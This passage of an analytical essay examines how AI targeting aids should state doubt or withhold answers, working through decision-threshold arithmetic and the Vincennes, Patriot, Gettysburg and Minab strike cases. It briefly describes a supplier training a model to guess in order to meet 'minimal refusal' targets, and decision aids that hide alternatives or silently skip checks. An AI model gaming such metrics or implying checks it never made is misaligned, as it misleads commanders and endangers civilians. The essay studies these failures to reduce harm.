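Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised chained targeting algorithms, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. She also objects to private companies making wartime decisions, including those about guardrails, that are legally the state's responsibility. A developer can measure how often its model is right at a given level of confidence, but it doesn't know whether a particular delay would endanger a ship or only hold up a briefing.

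The commander knows the situation, but a commander who can lower the verification threshold at will is most likely to do so under pressure, when a check might matter most. The military as an institution can set thresholds in advance, with different ones for incoming missiles and fixed buildings, and it also has the legal duty to verify. But the headquarters that sets the thresholds may also be demanding a thousand decisions an hour.

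It would be reasonable for the developer to measure error rates and for the military to set thresholds for each type of target before operations begin. A commander could override a threshold in a particular case but would have to record the reason. Congress or an inspector could then see how often commanders did so, and for which targets.

Any such arrangement would have to count withheld answers separately from refusals. If a contract rewarded a supplier for "minimal refusal rates" and counted every non-answer as a refusal, the supplier could meet the target by training the model to guess. The categories FitzGerald and colleagues used would avoid this because they distinguish a model that refuses to discuss a missile launcher from one that lacks the information to identify it.

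## The case for answering with stated doubt, and a rule for when to wait

Supporters of answering with stated doubt would have the aid tell the officer watching the walled yard that the vehicle is probably a launcher but has a 30 percent chance of being a crane. The officer would then weigh the harm each choice could cause and decide what to do.

The model and the commander are each better placed to handle a different part of the decision. The model can compare the vehicle's outline with thousands of others and estimate how often such a shape turns out to be a launcher. The commander knows that a friendly convoy will come within range of the yard in ten minutes. An article on campaign planning in War on the Rocks, a website for national security specialists, argues that more analysis can't settle which risks are acceptable, and calls that judgment a human "function of command".

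When an aid gives its best guess or withholds an answer, it weighs one kind of mistake against another without anyone noticing. An aid that reports "launcher" whenever the probability passes 50 percent treats striking a crane and sparing a launcher as equally bad. If the aid answers only above 90 percent and the officer won't fire without an answer, together they treat striking a crane as nine times as bad as sparing a launcher. Either weighting might be right for a given yard, but the commander didn't choose it.

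### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The screen is full of buildings and heat signatures, and the software highlights one. The commander then stops choosing among targets and only approves or rejects the highlighted one. Talbert calls this the triage trap.

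Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the commander never sees the other targets. Training people to be sceptical helps with automation bias, but a sceptical commander still can't pick an option the software didn't display. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to specify when software must show rival explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

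Talbert saw something similar while playing the enemy side in a training exercise. That side's AI system was monitoring a hotel's cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera's footage below feeds with stronger matches and failed to track the person. After another sensor suggested that the person had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised an uneven walk. Talbert offers the episode only as an illustration. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, and *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, also warn that decision aids can narrow what a commander considers.

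Flagging doubt about an answer only partly solves the problem. "Could be a crane" gives the commander one other explanation for one vehicle, but it doesn't reveal the three other vehicles that the software ranked too low to show. A commander who wants a choice of targets also needs a list of those vehicles.

Talbert would also show analysts the recommendation first and withhold the software's probability until they had recorded their own judgment. This is meant to prevent the anchoring that Dorsey worries about, although the recommendation itself could also anchor them. It is compatible with a flagged answer if the analyst judges the video without the probability and the commander then receives both the judgment and the probability. That adds a step, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards must give way to speed in missile defence, where survival depends on seconds.

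### When waiting is worth its cost

A commander who has a probability still needs to decide whether to act on it or wait for a check. The arithmetic for that choice comes from research on pattern recognition. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 was studying when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to identify one. Chow later worked out how the error rate depends on the rejection rate in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for declining, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 80 percent.

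Chow's rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which doesn't suit targeting when one possible mistake is hitting a crane and the other is sparing a launcher. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives a version for two kinds of mistake that differ in severity and credits it to Pietraszek. That version applies directly to targeting.

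Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, A the harm from hitting a friend or civilian, B the harm from sparing an attacker, and d the harm from waiting for a check that settles whether the contact is hostile. The expected harm is (1−p)A from firing at once and pB from never firing. Waiting causes only d, because the commander makes no mistake after the check.

Waiting beats holding fire if d is less than pB, which means that p must be above d/B. It beats firing if d is less than (1−p)A, which means that p must be below 1−d/A. So waiting is best when

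d/B < p < 1 − d/A

As d grows, the two limits move closer together until they meet at d = AB/(A+B). Above that value, waiting is never best, and the commander should fire if p is above A/(A+B) and hold fire if it is below.

Suppose both mistakes are equally bad, with A = B = 100. If the harm from waiting is 5, waiting is the best choice at any probability from 5 to 95 percent. If the harm is 30, the range shrinks to between 30 and 70 percent. If the harm is 50, the range disappears, and the commander should go with whichever answer is more likely.

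For the vehicle in the yard, p is 70 percent. The average loss is 30 from firing at once and 70 from holding fire, so the officer should wait for the radar if the average loss from the delay is less than 30.

Now suppose the target is either a launcher or an ambulance with people inside, and set A at 1,000. At a 70 percent chance of a launcher, firing loses 300 on average, while holding fire still loses only 70. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses no more than 70. If it would lose more, the officer should hold fire. Firing becomes the best choice only when the chance of a launcher is above 91 percent, however much the delay would lose. Running out of time to check is a reason to stop waiting, but it doesn't justify firing, even though officers may feel that they have to shoot.

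By contrast, the calculation favors firing on weak evidence when a missile may be heading for a ship. If losing the ship counts as 1,000 units of harm, a mistaken shot counts as 100 and there is no time for a check, the crew should fire at any probability above 9 percent. At 10 percent, though, nine contacts in ten are harmless. If some of those could be airliners, 100 is far too low a value for the harm of a mistaken shot.

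Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower limit, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013), Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues applied these limits to a rapid malaria test in rural Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, a feverish child under five had a 63 percent chance of malaria. Counting only deaths, the upper limit was about 3 percent, so they recommended treating these children without a test.

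For adults in the same season the chance was 25 percent, between the limits of 3 and 61 percent, so testing made sense on health grounds. But the test cost €0.71, and when Bisoffi and colleagues put a money value on everything, they found that it could be worth at most €0.64, so testing wasn't worth the price at any probability. This "maximal test cost" of €0.64 corresponds to AB/(A+B) in the targeting rule. The comparison is limited because a mistaken strike does far more harm than an unnecessary course of pills. Nurses can treat on a weak suspicion because treatment carries little risk. Bisoffi and colleagues assumed one death per 10,000 treatments and thought even that was probably too high.

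### When the check can be wrong

A radar pass can also mistake a crane for a launcher. Suppose the check reports "launcher" for a fraction a of the harmless vehicles and "harmless" for a fraction b of the launchers, and the officer always follows its result. The expected loss from waiting is then d + (1−p)aA + pbB, where d is the loss from the delay and the other two terms are the expected losses from wrong results. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the limits for an unreliable tuberculosis test when testing itself causes no loss. Including the loss from waiting changes the lower limit to (d+aA)/(aA+(1−b)B) and the upper one to ((1−a)A−d)/((1−a)A+bB).

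The table shows when waiting is best for a perfect check and for one that is wrong one time in ten in either direction. B is 100 throughout.

| Cost of waiting | A = 100, perfect check | A = 100, check 10% wrong | A = 1,000, perfect check | A = 1,000, check 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% to 95% | 15% to 85% | 5% to 99.5% | 55% to 98% |
| 30 | 30% to 70% | 40% to 60% | 30% to 97% | 68% to 96% |
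| 50 | never | never | 50% to 95% | 79% to 93% |

The maximum acceptable loss from waiting also falls, from AB/(A+B) to (1−a−b) times that amount. If A = B = 100 and the check is wrong one time in ten (a = b = 0.1), the maximum drops from 50 to 40.

An unreliable check weakens the case for waiting most when A is large. With A at 1,000 and a loss of 5 from the delay, the lower limit rises from 5 to 55 percent. Below that, the officer does better to hold fire without checking, because if the radar wrongly reported a launcher, the officer would strike an ambulance.

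A check isn't worth even a short wait if none of its possible results would change the decision. In a medical example from National Academies Press, a patient has a 90 percent chance of disease before an exercise test. An abnormal result raises that to 98 percent and a normal one lowers it to 76 percent, but many doctors would treat the patient either way. In the yard, a radar that is wrong three times in ten would raise a 70 percent estimate to 84 percent or lower it to 50. If the target might instead be an ambulance, the officer needs 91 percent to fire, so neither result would justify a strike. A second model that looks at the same drone video may help even less, since it will probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

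The rule also assumes that a delay does the same harm whatever the vehicle is. In practice, waiting is harmful mainly if the vehicle is a launcher, which might fire or drive away. Hu's general formula allows a separate loss from waiting in each case. If the loss is 30 when the vehicle is a launcher and zero when it is a crane, the average loss is 21 at a 70 percent chance that it is a launcher. With A = B = 100, the officer should then wait, whereas a flat loss of 30 made waiting and firing equally good. A staff that uses one figure for every delay will therefore tend to fire too early.

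All of these limits also assume that p is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, so the rule's usefulness depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is.

### Where the costs come from

No commander with two minutes left will assign an ambulance a value of 1,000. The rule requires only ratios, such as how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but people find even these difficult. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, most doctors said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if its probability was at least 20 to 50 percent, while the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment was 2 or 3 percent.

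One explanation is that the doctors minded causing a death by treatment more than allowing one by doing nothing. That preference may be a mistake or a defensible moral view, and the arithmetic doesn't show which. A commander could share it, or have the opposite preference if the unit has just lost soldiers. This is a good reason to discuss the harms of acting and of waiting before an operation, when nobody is under fire.

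Armed forces already do this without numbers. The order "weapons tight" implies that a mistaken shot is much worse than a missed attacker, and "weapons free" implies the reverse. Under a stricter order, "weapons hold", crews fire only when under attack or on a formal order, according to Wikipedia's *Weapons Tight*. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) lists these orders among the tools a senior air defence commander can delegate to the tactical level. Headquarters could likewise set A and B for each type of target in advance and leave the officer at the screen to estimate d, which depends most on the situation at that moment.

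The law of war limits how a commander may act on the result. With A = B = 100 and a loss of 30 from delay, the rule favours firing at 75 percent, but Article 57 of Additional Protocol I may still require a ten-minute radar pass if one is feasible. A commander also could not escape the duty to civilians by assigning a low value to their lives.

### What a flagged answer contains

To apply the rule, an officer needs more than a label and a percentage. A useful flag contains the answer, its probability, the main alternative, the age of the sources, the check not yet made and how long that check would take. For the yard, it could read:

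> Probably launcher, 70%. Could be crane. Site file two years old. No radar pass yet: 10 minutes.

That is 17 words, and an adult who reads four words a second gets through it in under five seconds.

The 70 percent is p. The alternative helps the officer judge A, because "could be crane" and "could be ambulance" call for different decisions at the same probability. The age of the file matters because the 70 percent may rest on outdated information. The officer needs the last item to estimate d. The check takes ten minutes and the deadline is two minutes away, so the officer can ask whoever set the deadline whether it can be extended.

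The probability needs to be precise only near the limit where the decision changes. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of that limit the probability lies. If the limit is 80 percent, 88 and 96 percent lead to the same decision. An aid that doesn't know the commander's costs can't tell where the limit is, so it is safer to give the number.

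Knowing what kind of doubt the aid has would also help the officer. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguity, where the evidence fits two labels, from novelty, where the model had little or no similar training data. The shape in the yard is ambiguous, and a radar pass could resolve it. If the model had never encountered that type of vehicle, a second image might not help, and the aid should add the three words "unlike training examples" so that the officer knows to ask a human specialist.

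### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

Intelligence analysts had to explain their doubts to busy readers long before language models existed. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires most of what the flag contains. Analysts must put the main message first, describe the quality and age of their sources, and assess plausible alternatives. They must also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds.

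The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which people often confuse. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence is how good the analyst thinks the basis for that judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. For likelihood, analysts choose from seven bands, which run from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write "The vehicle is likely a launcher" and then "We have low confidence in this judgment because the site file is two years old."

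An officer needs to know both the probability and how much confidence to place in it. Suppose two vehicles each have a 70 percent chance of being a launcher. For the first, the staff have already used radar, fresh imagery and intercepted signals, and the evidence is still mixed. For the second, they have one minute of video. The average loss from firing now is the same for both. But one radar pass could easily raise the second estimate to 95 percent or lower it to 20, while the first will probably stay near 70 whatever the staff do next. Low confidence therefore often means that waiting would be useful, provided that someone can get the missing evidence.

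Using separate scales for likelihood and confidence has caused trouble in practice. In a paper written in 2019, the National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) criticised confidence levels because senior readers found them confusing, agencies defined them differently, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. NIU calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable", and gives the example of an analyst with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. Thin evidence can't support near certainty. An aid that displayed "launcher, 97%, low confidence" would have the same problem, and its developers should lower the number.

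The bands can also be too wide to guide a decision. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 percent. If A = B = 100 and delay causes a loss of 30, the officer should wait at 60 percent and fire at 75, but an analyst would call both "likely". For a decision aid, a percentage and a named gap in the evidence ("no radar pass yet") are clearer than "likely" and "low confidence".

The Defense Intelligence Agency once tried something close to this. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that the agency's director in the 1970s, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. According to NIU, the agency ran a trial in 1976 that expressed probability as a percentage and confidence in the sources as a letter. It dropped the trial, though some later reports still gave chances out of ten or percentages.

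### Who reads a caveat in a crisis?

An officer with two minutes left may see "launcher" and skip the stated doubt if it is in a paragraph of small print. The risk is smaller if the doubt is expressed in a few words with fixed meanings, like those combat pilots already use on the radio. In Wikipedia's *Multiservice tactical brevity code*, a list of standard US terms, "bogey" means a contact whose identity is unknown. "Bandit" means an identified enemy, but the definition keeps identification separate from the decision to fire by adding that the word doesn't give anyone authority to engage. A pilot who asks a controller to "declare" a contact may hear "unable". These words let crews express doubt quickly enough for air combat, but pilots spend years learning them, so an aid's flags would also need fixed wording and regular practice.

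An aid can also attach fewer flags. If headquarters has set A and B for a type of target, the developers can work out where a check could change the decision and save prominent flags for those cases. With A = B = 100 and a loss of at least 5 from delay, the aid needs to show only the number for a vehicle at 98 percent, but should add a prominent flag for one at 70 percent. ODNI's directive warns analysts against boilerplate when they explain whether a judgment has changed, and the aid's flags should avoid it too. Experiments are needed to find out whether hurried officers act on even a short, rare flag.

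### Doubt as a way to shift blame

Critics can also object that stating doubt is an easy way to avoid blame. A developer who puts "may contain errors, verify before use" under every answer can blame the officer for any mistake, and the officer learns nothing about the yard from the warning. Human analysts face the same temptation. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce "the risk of being wrong", but their apparent habit of choosing "moderate" confidence suggests that the instruction hasn't fully worked.

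It is easier to hold an aid to account for a number than for a disclaimer, provided someone goes back to check. Suppose an aid gives "70 percent" with 200 answers and later imagery confirms 190 of them. The aid was badly underconfident, and the military can demand a correction. "Verify before use" gives the military no such grounds because it is never wrong. ODNI likewise asks analysts for clear, precise judgments so that others can assess their accuracy.

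A specific flag moves some responsibility to the commander. An officer who reads "no radar pass yet: 10 minutes", has ten minutes and fires anyway should have to explain why. Talbert proposes that whoever authorises a strike should first state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment, but warns that under pressure such steps can become a ritual. If headquarters instead allowed the officer only two minutes for a fixed building, the flag documents a check the officer had no time to make, so the log should also record the deadline and who set it.

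## What past shootdowns and the Minab strike show about haste

When a fast decision goes badly wrong, investigators work out what the machine displayed, what the crew believed and what nobody checked. They have done this for several air defence accidents and, less openly, for the strike on the school in Minab.

### The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force, and flew towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, mistook the aircraft for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

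Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the radar and transponder data recorded by Aegis, the ship's air defence system. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, but the data showed it climbing throughout and passing 12,000 feet at 380 knots around the time of the launch. They had also reported a transponder code in Mode II that they associated with Iranian F-14s. Aegis had recorded a code from the aircraft in Mode III, which airliners use, but none in Mode II. The investigators thought an operator had probably left his IFF equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

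Aegis supplied accurate evidence, but the crew had to identify the aircraft from it. The radar measured height, speed and course, but not the type of aircraft. The Mode III code fitted an airliner but didn't prove that it was one, because military aircraft use Mode III too. Some later accounts claim that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew overruled it, but the investigation did not go that far.

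The displays made it harder to tell whether a contact was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so someone had to read a number on a small display, wait, and read it again. At a climb of 2,000 feet a minute, the number rises by more than 300 feet in ten seconds. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, so the crew had time for this check. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the investigation as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the Navy to look at ways of marking contacts on the large screens as ascending or descending.

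The crew did try other checks. They looked for the flight in a timetable but missed it; it had taken off 27 minutes late. They sent radio warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner's pilots couldn't hear. Somebody called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged it. But the investigators concluded that once a few people had heard "F-14", they unconsciously distorted later readings to fit. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that investigations of the shootdown blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Rogers in effect received his own crew's best guess, without the doubt that should have come with it.

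### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a US ground-based air defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot batteries also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

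In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, as the army psychologist John Hawley recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and contacts are easier to misidentify. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf war, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for manual control. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco credit the automatic mode with successes against ballistic missiles in both that war and the 2003 Iraq war, and blame misclassified contacts for what they call an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly aircraft.

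The Tornado was returning from a mission when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules let a battery fire on such missiles in self-defense, and a British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The system didn't show them how little evidence supported the classification. The Defense Science Board found that the links between Patriot, the fleet's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes were far weaker than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. A call to someone with a wider view of the sky might have saved the Tornado, but a minute leaves little time for a call even when the link works, and some batteries had a weak connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

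After that loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target without firing. This resembles withholding an answer, except that they withheld the shot. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and hit the F/A-18.

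The pause had added time but no new evidence, and it ended with an order that nobody intended as a decision to fire. A second radar, away from the interference, would probably have shown no missile. The tactical director also needed to know which mode the batteries were in, but Hawley suggests that he either didn't know or forgot in the heat of the moment.

An army board recommended a reprimand because the evidence available after the launch was enough to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls that hindsight. In his view, the crews trusted the system because the army had trained them to. He had described the danger in a 1992 paper, and the army later reduced its crews' training and experience. The Defense Science Board warns that there is often too little data to identify causes, but it agrees that the army trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

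The Air Force responded to the second loss with far more caution, barring Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could get that approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. If it had, people on the ground might have been killed or injured while a battery waited for approval.

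By 2017 the army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching trainees to question its classifications. Hawley still found training times too short. Tests of new software kept revealing similar errors, especially when events departed from the script.

### Why most alarms can be false in a friendly sky

The Defense Science Board's figures also show how a very accurate system can be wrong most of the time. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. That ratio is a base rate, meaning how common something is before any evidence about the particular case.

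A hypothetical system labels 99 percent of enemy missiles and only 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft as hostile. If it processes 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, it raises about four false alarms for each real one. An officer who hears an alarm should therefore put the chance of a real missile at only about 20 percent.

More generally, if the system labels a fraction s of enemies and a fraction f of friends as hostile, and R friends fly for every enemy, the share of alarms that are right is

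s / (s + fR)

The table gives that share for a system that catches 99 percent of enemies.

| Friends labelled hostile | 4,000 friends per enemy | 100 friends per enemy | 10 friends per enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 71% | 99% | 99.9% |

A Patriot alarm is almost certainly real during a mass attack but probably a mistake on an ordinary day over Iraq, even though the software is the same. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war its crews were fighting.

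The 20 percent figure is an illustration, and Patriot did much better. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, so about 82 percent of the engagements were against real missiles. Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights is a very low error rate, roughly one in 20,000, but nearly one engagement in five was still a mistake. These figures count engagements rather than labels, and people may have stopped other false alarms before anything was fired. The number of flights also understates the chances for error, because with 60 batteries in the field, the board puts the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

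An aid that scores 99 percent in testing therefore shouldn't display "99 percent" beside an alarm. It should combine the evidence with the current traffic and display the 20 percent. By the rule in the previous section, a crew with no time for a check should still fire at 20 percent if letting a missile through would be more than four times as bad as shooting down a friend. Commanders in Iraq worried about chemical warheads, and one landing on a crowded base could be far worse than that. But an officer who thinks the alarm is 99 percent reliable won't realise that the two harms need to be compared.

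Even an imperfect second check can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it confirms every real missile and wrongly confirms one in ten of the aircraft mislabelled as missiles. False alarms then fall from four per real missile to 0.4, and the share of alarms that are correct rises from 20 to 71 percent. The second check has to fail for different reasons from the first, which is why a radio reply is useful alongside radar. In Iraq this check was Mode IV, the encrypted form of IFF, which the board said "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed the fault, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

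### A failed IFF that the crew didn't know about

Two decades later, IFF failed again. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jet for another cruise missile. The two airmen ejected and survived. The Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

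TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that IFF would have properly identified the jets, but it wasn't working and the sailors on watch didn't know that. It had failed on and off during the deployment, sometimes displaying stale signals, and nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Other sources of evidence were also weak. The data link that shares aircraft positions between units had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours and days. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

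A contact's silence is evidence that it is hostile only if the ship's own equipment works. Suppose one contact in ten is hostile, and a working system gets replies from 95 percent of friendly aircraft and no hostile ones. Silence is then 20 times as common among enemies as among friends, and a silent contact has about a 69 percent chance of being hostile. If the ship's equipment has failed, nobody replies, and the chance stays at 10 percent. A display that reads "no reply" looks the same in both cases.

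A decision aid could help with this problem. If known friendly aircraft have also stopped replying, the fault is probably on the ship, and the aid should display "IFF not working" instead of "no reply". An intermittent fault would be harder to catch, but a long run of missing or stale replies would still be a clue.

A crew that believes a cruise missile is closing in may have less than a minute, which is too little time to diagnose an IFF problem. The Gettysburg's crew had weeks to deal with the problem, or at least to make sure that everyone on watch knew about it. They could also have settled beforehand which aircraft would be landing and when. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning the strikes that those aircraft flew that night.

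Press accounts differ on whether anyone tried to stop the shooting. TWZ reports calls to cease fire that the crew ignored or didn't hear. In others, nearly five minutes passed without a cease-fire order. The investigators held the commanding officer responsible and called the decision to engage "neither responsible nor prudent", but added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem went well beyond one ship. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

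### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children, and has identified all 157 by name. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 students. Early counts were higher, with Iranian state media reporting 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

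The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Central Command's Admiral Cooper testified that the event "correlated" with a US attack. By late November the Pentagon still had not published its findings. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed these changes and wrote a note about them. The digital tool that held the note was not connected to the official target database, so commanders never received it. The Decoder's *The US military used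 AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times's reporting, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry.

That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had warned of long-standing problems with it in 2020. So on the morning of the strike, the official record still described a Revolutionary Guard facility. Exactly what Maven displayed to the staff isn't public, but Maven can't correct that record, and nothing in the entry would have given the staff reason to doubt it.

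The deadline here was much longer than the one on the Gettysburg. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the compound was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades. People would normally have reviewed such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A current satellite photo or an internet search would have been enough to raise the alarm, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The military also had an optional procedure for testing the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

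A flagged answer for this building might have read:

> Revolutionary Guard facility. Last image: 2019. Not checked against public maps: 5 minutes.

Knowing the imagery's date might not have been enough to save the school. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, so it dated from about 2019. By then the new entrances were at least three years old and the play area about two. If both reports are right, the picture was out of date but still recent enough to show the evidence, and nobody had checked it for signs of a school. An aid would have needed to compare the picture with the record, or at least to identify the check that nobody had made.

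### People or software?

In the first explanations of the Minab strike, in March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause and that human error was more probable, according to Gizmodo. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI could have prevented the strike because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Minab alongside the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz and a 2021 US attack in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians.

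By September, the reported causes also included reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) attributes the strike to old intelligence, cuts to staff working on civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. The headline overstates the findings, since people relying too much on a system doesn't mean the system chose the school. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who also described compressed timelines and an incorrect classification of the site.

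Some Central Command staff had assumed that Maven would flag outdated or inconsistent information about a possible target. Palantir's spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports both positions from the American coverage in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The staff's assumption had some basis, because Palantir's 2023 brochure for its targeting board had advertised a warning about how quickly intelligence goes stale. It isn't public whether Central Command had such a warning switched on.

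The explanations conflict less than the headlines suggest. People let the record go out of date, and the first failures came years before the strike. Some of the staff who might have caught the mistake then apparently thought a machine was checking for it. When an aid displays no warning, the user may conclude that it checked and found nothing wrong, but in Minab it may never have checked. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem with IFF, where the lack of a reply was weaker evidence than it seemed.

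It is harder to say how much the campaign's speed contributed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing targets and that mistakes will follow. Yet the military had had about seven years to move one note from one system to another, and a slower campaign with the same database could have hit the same building. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, has found that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He warned that AI copying existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. On his account, haste makes these errors more likely to go unnoticed and lets the military make more of them in a day.

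Officials who speak to reporters may also have reasons to prefer one explanation. Those who run the databases benefit if the software is blamed, and supporters of Maven benefit if the analysts are. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell how much weight the inquiry gave to each cause.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes a version of Maven that reassesses intelligence, flags anomalies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Staff had reportedly thought the earlier version already did some of this. They now also draw more on public sources and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026)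 describes the company's new focus on civilian protection. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

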